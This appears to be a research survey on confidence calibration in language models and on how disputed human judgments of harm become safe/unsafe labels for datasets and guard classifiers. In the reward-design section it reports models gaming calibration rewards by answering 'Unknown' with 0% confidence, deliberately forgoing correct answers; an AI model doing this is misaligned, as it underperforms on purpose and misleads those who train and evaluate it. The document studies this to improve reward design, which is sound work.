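Yaldiz and colleagues propose training the final answer separately. If the answer is right, the target assigns it a probability of 100%, and if it is wrong, the target splits the probability evenly among the options. This cut the expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 14.8% to 10.6%, with accuracy of 82.4%. However, the targets are too high. If a model is right on 80% of safe-or-unsafe decisions, the average target for its answer is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%.

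### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also state its confidence after its answer, and the reward can then depend on both. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct answer earns 1 whether the model gives its confidence as 51% or 99%. This reward doesn't push the stated confidence up, but it also doesn't correct it if it starts out too high.

The Brier score can correct it. Let c be the stated confidence and p the true chance that the answer is right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of the confidence in either case, its average is:

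p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

This reward is highest at c = p, so the best policy reports its true chance of being right. The reward there is p², which grows with accuracy, so the policy also gains by answering as accurately as it can.

The correctness reward is essential. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out when a model can gain by getting questions wrong on purpose:

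| Reward | If right | If wrong | Average reward at c = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² |
| Right or wrong, plus double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 2p² − p |

With the Brier score alone, a model that gives a nonsense answer and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score. With the double penalty, nonsense scores higher than an honest attempt whenever p is below 50%, because 2p² − p is then negative.

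Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a set of reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

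The double penalty hurt accuracy most on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some models just answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On one set of math problems it did no harm, even on the hard ones, but on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The formula shows how much reward a policy can earn, but it doesn't show whether training will find that policy. The single Brier penalty lowered accuracy only slightly in this experiment, and on one of the math sets the model's confidence ended up close to its actual accuracy.

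RLCR combines a reward for correctness with a single Brier penalty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that it still reduces accuracy. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, the direction of training that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the words of the solution for correctness and separately rewards the confidence statement for being close to a target.

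The target for the model's confidence is partly the share of eight attempts at the same question that were right. If six of the eight succeed, that share is 0.75. The share serves the same purpose for facts as a soft label does for preferences. It matters here because DCPO penalizes the absolute distance from the target, not the squared distance. If the target were a single right-or-wrong result with a 70% chance of success, the average distance would be 0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c, where c is the confidence the model claims, and it would be smallest when the model claimed 100%.

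These are the results for Qwen3-8B with stated confidence, averaged over five sets of competition math problems:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, right or wrong only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Both calibration rewards cut the ECE by more than 60% compared with GRPO. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. RLCR scored four points below the GRPO model's 60.4% when the GRPO prompt didn't ask for a confidence statement, but the difference was only one point when both models had to state their confidence. Ma and colleagues emphasize the 2024 AIME, a math competition, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so that gap is about two problems.

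### How far human labels are to blame

In the math experiments, a program checked every answer, so there were no annotators to please and no votes to combine into a single label. Overconfidence was still a problem. During GRPO training, the average probability that Qwen3-8B gave to its own responses rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Ma and colleagues also measured calibration error only where confidence exceeded accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. So reducing human judgments to single labels can't be the whole cause of overconfidence about facts.

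Even this result depends on how one measures confidence. The ordinary ECE of the same probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as the model got more problems right. When confidence was taken from the model's own statements, both measures improved. So a right-or-wrong reward made the model's probabilities more extreme but did not make its stated confidence less accurate.

Collapsed labels may still contribute to overconfidence, since they produce more concentrated policies, which could also be more certain about factual questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study that attributes poor calibration to preference collapse, but also a 2023 study that attributes it mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data, neither of which needs human votes. Where a question has a right answer, replacing majority labels with vote shares could make the training signal less accurate.

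Raters' preference for confident wording is the most likely reason that training on human judgments makes models overconfident about facts. Keeping the vote shares wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because accurate shares would still reflect that preference, as they do the preference for typical text.

A direct test would compare the factual calibration of policies trained on vote shares with that of policies trained on majority labels, but none of these studies ran one.

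### Confidence in the model's own answers

Chat models also rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the six post-trained models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options as the answer. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, then asked how likely it was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the average probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher, and the average stated percentage was 18 points higher. With verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the gap was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

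One would expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. They recommend moving the answer into the user's turn before asking the model about it, which requires no retraining and lowered the calibration error in nearly every test.

The test favors that remedy, though, because the models judged all four options for every question. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would lower the error. When the answers appeared as the models' own, the models gave the four options a total probability of 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answers to the user's turn reduced this to between 135% and 243%, still well above 100%, the most that the probabilities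 of four competing answers can add up to. The prompts for stated percentages also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The bias also appeared on math problems and open-ended questions, so it isn't limited to multiple choice. But the study didn't test for it at different stages of training, so we can't say that preference training causes it.

### Predicting how people disagree

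A model that is well calibrated about facts may still be poor at predicting how annotators will vote. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF-trained chat models with reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training centers on checkable answers. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and each reasoning model had a chat counterpart built on the same base. Each model predicted what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a particular emotion in it, or prefer one of two responses from HelpSteer2.

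The main measure was the average distance between the predicted and actual shares. On a random sample of items, the reasoning models were closer than the chat models in 62% of the matched comparisons. They were closer in only 18% on 200 items per task that had sharply divided people, with between a third and a half in the minority. Asking the reasoning models to reason for longer didn't help on the divided items. Chat models, by contrast, usually predicted better when they reasoned step by step first.

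The reasoning models may predict lopsided votes whether or not people agree, which would explain both results. Such predictions work on a random sample, where most items have a clear majority, but fail on divided items. However, a chat model could do well on the divided items just by predicting close to 50% every time, since a constant answer of 50% would never be off by more than 17 points. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement on the random sample is a better test of whether a model can tell which items divide people, and the difference between the two kinds of model on that test wasn't statistically significant.

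It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the reward. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning only on the largest R1 model. It made the smaller ones by fine-tuning existing models on R1's written solutions, so they may have learned to argue toward one answer from those examples alone.

The way of asking mattered more than the type of model. In more than 90% of comparisons, asking directly for the percentage of people who would choose an answer worked better than sampling ten predictions and counting them, by both measures of disagreement. For the job-offer pair, a developer should therefore ask what share of people would prefer the recommendation rather than ask ten times which response people prefer. Examples with known vote shares improved predictions for hate speech but worsened them on HelpSteer2, the only task that involved preferences between chatbot responses.

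## From disputed judgments of harm to a safe or unsafe label

Few safety datasets record what share of people find a text hateful, though a developer can ask a model to estimate it. Instead, someone writes a policy, someone turns it into questions on a rating form, people or models answer them, and a rule converts the answers to "safe" or "unsafe". Disagreement about harm can be lost at any of these steps.

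### The rules of three datasets

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of questions and answers from Peking University. Annotators label a question-answer pair safe only if they find no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They judge the question and answer together, so a pair with a dangerous question can still be safe if the answer is good. For example, if the answer to the lock request is to call a locksmith, the pair is safe whatever the annotator thinks of the request. The guidelines use examples to settle some hard cases. Telling a user that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine counts as unsafe because someone could get hurt, but a false account of what happened on January 6, 2021 counts as safe because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality.

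A pair is labeled safe only if no category is ticked, so one mistaken tick is enough to label a harmless pair unsafe. If an annotator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly ticking each category, a harmless pair has a 25% chance of being labeled unsafe.

The first release had one annotator for each of its 30,207 pairs. The second has 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, so it keeps the dissenting votes. Annotators agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68% of the time, a kappa of about 0.63. They also rated their confidence in each judgment, but the safety label doesn't include these ratings.

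In *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators judged each test item in the WildGuardMix dataset and could answer "unsure". The majority answer became the label, and the team dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was.

Most of the 86,759 training items never had such a vote. Models wrote most of the prompts to be harmful or harmless, GPT-4 checked the labels of many items, and OpenAI's moderation service labeled the prompts from real users. When people reviewed 500 of GPT-4's labels, their majority vote matched 92% of the prompt labels and 82% of the response labels.

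The third dataset is NVIDIA's Aegis. Ghosh (2024), in *AEGIS*, describes about 12 annotators in the United States who worked without seeing one another's labels. They could mark ambiguous content "Needs Caution". NVIDIA then trained a "permissive" classifier that treats this category as safe and a "defensive" one that treats it as unsafe (*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, 2024).

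*WildGuard* compares the two on prompts. It uses F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are really unsafe, P, with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| Benchmark | Permissive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.7 | 67.5 |
| ToxicChat | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Aegis | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 70.5 | 77.7 |
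| Average | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Giving the ambiguous cases the opposite label changed individual scores by up to seven points but left the average the same. The last two benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier can't lose points on them by flagging too many prompts.

Researchers who reuse a dataset may add their own rules. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) takes a majority vote on prompts in the second version of Aegis and counts ties as unsafe. With two annotators, a prompt that 40% of people consider unsafe would be labeled unsafe 64% of the time.

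### What 104 ratings per conversation reveal

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more ratings per item than the usual three to five. They recruited 123 Americans to judge a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

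Aroyo and colleagues gave raters a form with 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, each answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". A single "Yes" counted as a judgment of unsafe by that rater. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. They found a high level of disagreement. Since so few ratings were unsure, most of the disagreement was between raters who had reached a definite judgment, and an "Unsure" option would not capture it.

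With 104 ratings, an estimate of the share of people who consider a conversation unsafe is typically off by five percentage points or less. Small panels are much less reliable. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, 35% of three-person panels will label it unsafe, and two such panels will disagree 46% of the time.

People in the same demographic group also disagreed with one another, so a rater's race is a poor guide to that rater's vote. By one measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other racial groups did. By two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The measures may differ because members of a group that calls nearly everything safe will often agree, but a measure that corrects for chance discounts most of that agreement.

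A safety expert at the company also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. It differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. More raters wouldn't close this gap, because a majority of 104 is already fairly stable. (The researchers chose conversations to balance safe and unsafe labels, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.)

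### Three causes of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used the DICES ratings to study why people disagree about harm. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicts the rater's labels from what the conversation contains. They then looked for rules that didn't appear in a similar list fitted to the expert labels. They distinguish three causes:

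| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | Raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, though they were supposed to judge the reply | Clearer instructions, training and quality checks |
| Unclear policy | The chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question instead of refusing, and some raters found this unsafe | A rule that covers such replies |
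| Differing values | The chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labeled unsafe and raters with less education labeled safe | A decision about whose views should count |

Raters can disagree about harm because the policy has a gap, because their values differ, or because some of them judged the wrong part of the conversation. A remedy for one cause doesn't fix the others. Training raters doesn't fill a gap in the policy. A clearer policy specifies which values to apply, but it doesn't make raters share them. Consulting more groups doesn't correct the mistake of judging the wrong part of the conversation. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases without showing the developer which cause was responsible.

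The three "unsafe" votes on the lock request have several possible causes. The annotators may have been judging an answer they saw alongside the request. The policy may not mention requests with both innocent and criminal uses. Or the annotators may understand the policy and believe that nobody should get such advice from a chatbot.

In practice the causes are hard to separate. In another conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters labeled this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in values, but they treat other replies that changed the subject as a problem of unclear policy. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

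The analysis includes all 123 raters, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. The rule about the cough describes a single conversation, so it is weak evidence of a general difference between educational groups.

The study also found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labeled safe. It suggests adding those groups' rules to the majority's. But its rules can only mark a text unsafe, never safe, so any group could have a text labeled unsafe against the majority's judgment. The change would not help people who find the majority too strict, perhaps because they have been locked out of their own homes.

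### What merging categories hides

Merging detailed ratings into two classes also hides some disagreement. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on harmful requests in Bengali and English. Two native Bengali speakers sorted 300 of the responses into four classes: refusals, legal or institutional information only, partial help such as named tactics, and full instructions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.286. It rose to 0.586 after the team merged the first two classes into "safe" and the last two into "unsafe".

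If both annotators had used all four classes equally often, these figures would mean they chose the same class for 46% of the responses and the same side for 79%. They would have agreed on the side but not the class for about a third of the responses.

This matters a great deal to an operator who wants to block only full instructions, because the annotators' disputes may then fall on the line between safe and unsafe. It doesn't matter if the operator wants to block partial help too. The choice of line also changes the share of responses labelled unsafe, which across all the models was 53.6% with partial help counted as unsafe and 14.7% without it.

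Two safety classifiers differed just as widely, with Llama Guard 4 flagging 15.4% of the responses and gpt-oss-safeguard 62.1%. Different thresholds can't fully explain this gap, although Islam and colleagues attribute it to them. If Llama Guard 4 had only had a higher threshold for calling a response unsafe, and had flagged only responses that the study's main judge also considered unsafe, its kappa with that judge would have been about 0.27, but it was 0.014.

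For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students relabeled 1,275 prompts from the WildGuardMix training data without seeing the original labels. They rated each prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", which the researchers then reduced to two classes. As a result, a request for a comedy sketch about refugees, marked "uncertain harmful", got the same final label as a request for an insult about someone's hairy back, marked "completely harmful".

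Of all the relabeled prompts, 72.5% stayed on the same side, 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3% moved from harmful to safe. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the originally safe and originally harmful prompts, but all three add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the total.)

The team chose difficult prompts, to which a group of classifiers had given a 35–65% probability of being harmful, so these figures aren't an error rate for WildGuardMix. Students could flag nonsensical or overly ambiguous prompts for removal. The team discarded 11% of the annotations, mostly for this reason, so the hardest cases may be missing.

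It's also unclear how many of the original labels were wrong. The students' kappa with one another was 0.55 on two classes. If the classes were equally common, the students agreed with each other on about 78% of prompts and disagreed on 22%, not much less than the 27.5% on which they disagreed with the original labels. The new labels improved a classifier trained on the same prompts, but only from an average F1 of 80.0 to 81.1.

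### Graded labels

Some datasets keep a middle category or a scale, but these labels don't all record the same thing:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| "Needs Caution" (Aegis) | An annotator finds the content ambiguous |
| "Unsure" (DICES) | A rater can't decide |
| "Controversial" (Qwen3Guard) | Two versions of a model disagree |
| Middle levels (SafeAtlas-VL) | Three safety classifiers disagree |
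| 60% unsafe (vote share) | People disagree |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to dispute. To find examples, Alibaba split its training data in half. It trained a strict model and a loose one on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. Items that the two models labeled differently became "controversial". The lock request might well be labeled controversial too, but the procedure doesn't count how many people would object to it.

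An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose raised its F1 on OpenAI Moderation from 68.8 to 81.3 and lowered it on Aegis from 91.4 to 76.0. The threshold for labeling content unsafe evidently differs between the two benchmarks. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails* reports that evaluations on Aegis count "Needs Caution" as unsafe, which may partly explain the difference.

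The report's headline average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode scored higher on each one. Using one mode throughout gives 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. These lower figures are more realistic because an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers.

Benchmarks also differ in what they label. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined why labels flip when a dataset is judged under a different safety policy. It found borderline cases and mismatched categories, but also that some datasets label the prompt alone while others, such as BeaverTails, label the prompt and answer together. A harmful question with a harmless answer can therefore be correctly labeled "unsafe" when only the prompt is judged and "safe" when the answer is included.

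Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, use more than three classes. Their dataset has 1.5 million items, all involving images. They collected verdicts on requests and responses from Qwen3Guard, which has three possible answers, and from two classifiers with two each. They grouped the 12 possible combinations into five levels, from "safe core", where all three verdicts are safe, to "unsafe core", where all three are unsafe. They ordered the levels by checking how often items with each combination were unsafe in two existing datasets.

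A classifier trained on these levels predicts a probability for each one and converts the result to a risk score:

risk score = 100 × (average predicted level − 1) / 4

For example, an average level of 2.6 gives a score of 40. The team compared the levels with human judgments on 600 items, each rated by five people. The dataset's level matched the most common human rating 52.5% of the time and was within one level 83.8% of the time. The trained classifier did better, at 59.8% and 91.7%.

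The scale tracks how serious people think a risk is, at least roughly. But the test compared it with the most common rating, not with how much the five people's ratings differed. The classifiers can also disagree simply because Qwen3Guard takes only text as input, not the image. Language models often disagree about harm even when given the same input. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails items about drugs and weapons, and any two gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items.

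### When a single label is right

A good argument for keeping only one label is that an operator has to treat similar requests alike and so needs one rule. An annotator who departs from that rule has made a mistake. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive labeling. Descriptive labeling instead asks annotators for their own opinions and treats the results as a survey. The paper advises dataset builders to choose one approach and say which they chose. For content moderation, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach, with rules based on local hate speech law and model answers for borderline cases.

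BeaverTails is a good test of the argument because Ji and colleagues tried hard to enforce one policy. Of 200 candidates, they hired about 70 annotators who had each matched their answers at least 90% of the time on a test. They then checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed about whether a wrong answer counts as harmful and about how a chatbot should discuss marijuana legalization and gun control. Replacing one broad question with 14 narrower ones raised agreement by about 15%, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

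Much of the early disagreement thus came from unclear rules. The remaining disagreement also looks more like error than principled dissent. If two annotators each match the team's answer 90% of the time and err at random otherwise, they should agree with each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and they actually agreed 81.68% of the time. *CourtGuard* takes this as a sign that many cases are inherently borderline, but the annotators should have agreed more often if their errors had been concentrated in a few borderline pairs. The calculation is rough, since the two agreement rates may not measure quite the same thing.

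High agreement shows that annotators learned the team's policy, but other operators may not want that policy. The BeaverTails guidelines list "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" under violence and crime. Those guidelines make "unsafe" the correct label for such an answer, but a developer elsewhere who trains a model on the data also teaches it this rule, probably without noticing. The argument for a single label therefore holds only for operators who share the policy behind it.

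The policy also has to cover the case being rated. When the DICES raters disagreed about replies that changed the subject, the instructions were unclear about whether such a reply was good enough. Calling the dissenters wrong would have hidden a gap in the policy that needed fixing.

Even where the policy settles the matter, a majority vote may be a poor way to apply it, because voting corrects scattered mistakes but not those that most annotators make. If the expert labels in DICES are the standard, the majority of 104 raters mislabeled about a third of the conversations. A few well-trained annotators would have been cheaper and more accurate. If the aim is instead to learn what the public thinks, it makes sense to keep the vote share.

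A prescriptive label would be more useful if annotators recorded the reason for it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators rarely record which guideline they applied, and proposes that they do so for every item. If an operator later decided to allow advice on opening locks, it could then find the labels that depended on the old rule and change only those.

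## How far a safety classifier's confidence can be trusted

A classifier trained on hard "safe" and "unsafe" labels still computes a probability for each verdict. Operators can use that probability to decide whether to block content, let it through or send it to a human reviewer. This works well only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and in published tests guard models' probabilities are often off by ten percentage points or more.

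### From a verdict word to a probability

Most guard models are language models that answer with a verdict word. Before writing it, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to get a probability from these scores. It keeps only the scores of the two verdict words and rescales them so that the results add up to 1:

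P(unsafe) = e^(score of "unsafe") / (e^(score of "unsafe") + e^(score of "safe"))

P(unsafe) is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores, so only the gap matters, as with a reward margin. Suppose a classifier gives the lock request a score of 12.4 for "unsafe" and 12.0 for "safe". The gap is 0.4, so P(unsafe) is about 60%. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 hides how much probability went to other words. P(unsafe) would still be 60% if the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.3% and "safe" 0.2%.

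Training on hard labels keeps widening this gap, just as it widens a reward margin. A request labeled "unsafe" by three votes to two therefore moves the classifier toward certainty as strongly as one labeled "unsafe" unanimously.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers usually count a text as flagged if its probability of being unsafe is above 0.5. That is the best threshold only when a missed harm and a false alarm cost the same. Let M be the cost of letting harmful text through, F the cost of blocking harmless text, and p the probability that the text is harmful. Letting the text through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when:

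p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed harm, as it might be for an operator running a help line for locksmiths, the threshold is 0.8 and the system answers the lock request.

The formula assumes that p is accurate. Suppose that 30% of the requests to which a classifier gives a probability of 10% are harmful. With M = 4 and F = 1, the operator lets these requests through, because 10% is below the threshold of 20%. The average loss per request is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while blocking them would have reduced it to 0.7. An operator with enough labeled examples from its own users could avoid this, even with uncalibrated probabilities, by trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest average loss, but many operators have no such examples.

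Calibration matters more when an operator can also send a text to human review. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as routers that block a text, pass it or defer the decision. Suppose that passing a harmful text carries a loss of M, blocking a harmless one a loss of F, and human review a loss of R. Suppose also that reviewers always reach the right verdict. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, review has the lowest expected loss when R is less than both p × M and (1 − p) × F. With M = 4, F = 1 and R = 0.2, the operator should send every text with a probability between 5% and 80% to a reviewer. A classifier that gives nearly every text a probability close to 0 or 1 would send almost none, even if many were disputed.

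### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad study of how well guard models are calibrated. They tested nine models on 12 public datasets, using all nine to judge responses and six to judge prompts as well. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The highest averages were above 28%.

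When a classifier is nearly always close to 100% confident, its expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly its error rate, so it depends heavily on how often the classifier agrees with a benchmark's labels. WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. Benchmarks define unsafe content differently, so a classifier that applies its own policy perfectly can still look badly overconfident on a benchmark with another policy.

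A high ECE can also come from underconfidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high requires at least 87% of the verdicts to be right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 of the 35 points. The rest must come from prompts that WildGuard classified correctly but with only modest confidence. An operator would handle underconfidence differently from overconfidence, because it sends reviewers too many texts rather than too few.

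A guard's calibration also varies with the chatbot whose answers it judges. On answers to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for the chatbot Qwen and 37.3% for Koala. The subsets for some chatbots are small, but all nine guards showed large differences between chatbots.

Liu and colleagues traced some of the error to text that shouldn't affect the verdict. They had three versions of Llama Guard classify a response that consisted of a single space. After a safe prompt, the models put the average probability that this blank response was safe at about 63%. After an unsafe prompt, they put it at only 16% to 29%. The models were supposed to judge the response but were partly judging the prompt, as some of the DICES raters did.

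### Scoring the text under each label

*Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) attributes classifiers' overconfidence partly to their one-word verdicts. A classifier that has to get only one word right can rely on a few telltale phrases and ignore the rest of the text. The paper's guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how predictable the text would be if it were labeled "unsafe" and if it were labeled "safe".

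The guard hides about 15% of the tokens in the text and computes the probability of the hidden tokens under each label. It repeats this with three random choices of tokens and averages the results. The score is:

score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule makes P(unsafe) the logistic function of this score. A text that is 1.5 times as probable under "unsafe" has a score of 0.405 and a 60% probability of being unsafe. The assumption of equal frequency matters for borderline texts. If only 5% of an operator's traffic is harmful, the same text has about a 7% probability of being unsafe.

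The paper compares LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards on seven benchmarks. One of them, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, many with alarming words, so every flag is a false alarm. The F1 figures are averages over the six other benchmarks:

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 78.1 | 5.2% |
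| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.127 | 75.8 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 82.8 | 19.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.1605 | 0.166 | 35.7 | 2.0% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE and flagged far fewer harmless prompts than the two guards with a similar F1. But its ECE was less than one percentage point below Llama Guard 3's, and Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts as LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma flagged the fewest harmless prompts in this table because it flags very few prompts of any kind.

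The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard because it uses the model's strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's worst ECE, 0.269, was on OpenAI Moderation, where strict mode had a much lower F1 than loose mode in Alibaba's own tests. Part of the gap between 0.0875 and 0.1384 may therefore come from the choice of mode.

To test whether the method itself helps, the paper also used LLaDA-Guard's weights to predict the verdict word directly. Scoring the text under each label did better on all five benchmarks in this test, averaging an F1 of 83.3, compared with 79.2 for the verdict word. (These averages are calculated from the results on each benchmark; the paper's own table prints a higher average for LLaDA-Guard.) The test favors the new method because the weights were trained to score the text. The paper also reports no ECE or Brier scores for this test,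 so it doesn't establish that the method causes the better calibration, which could come from the training data or the underlying model.

The method seems to make the guard judge the right part of the conversation. The paper tested this with 250 pairs of conversations, in which the same safe response followed a safe prompt and an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It didn't rise for ShieldGemma, which predicts a verdict word but uses separate instructions for prompts and responses. Clearer instructions may therefore be an easier fix for this particular problem.

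Guards that write out their reasoning first can give almost every text an extreme score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one such guard with ResponseGuard, a smaller guard that reads the text once and returns a probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of texts a score of essentially 0 or 1, which leaves an operator no useful threshold to choose. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models that answer common-sense questions. In Na's test, asking the guard to reason again changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text, so counting verdicts over several attempts would rarely reveal any doubt.

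### Unfamiliar formats and rewording

Guard models increasingly have to judge more than chat messages. An operator may want one to check the log of an AI agent's actions or apply a policy supplied with the text. Pham and colleagues report that every public guard they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one such unfamiliar format.

Researchers fine-tuned a small version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, writing each case in up to five formats, from a single prompt to a log of several agents working together. One part of the loss compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. If the model is 95% confident on the single-prompt version but gives the correct label an average probability of only 70% on the others, training lowers its confidence. The loss penalizes overconfidence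 more than underconfidence, because an underconfident model can still pass the case to a reviewer.

On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, average ECE fell by 35 points and F1 rose by 45. Much of the drop in ECE probably came from the model getting more verdicts right. On ordinary prompts and responses, ECE changed by only 0.04 points on average, so the extra training didn't improve the calibration that the earlier benchmarks measure.

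Another approach is to leave the guard unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this for security guardrails on 13 datasets not used to train the second models. The predictions were better than assuming that the guard is always right, but the best pairing of guard and second model still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206.

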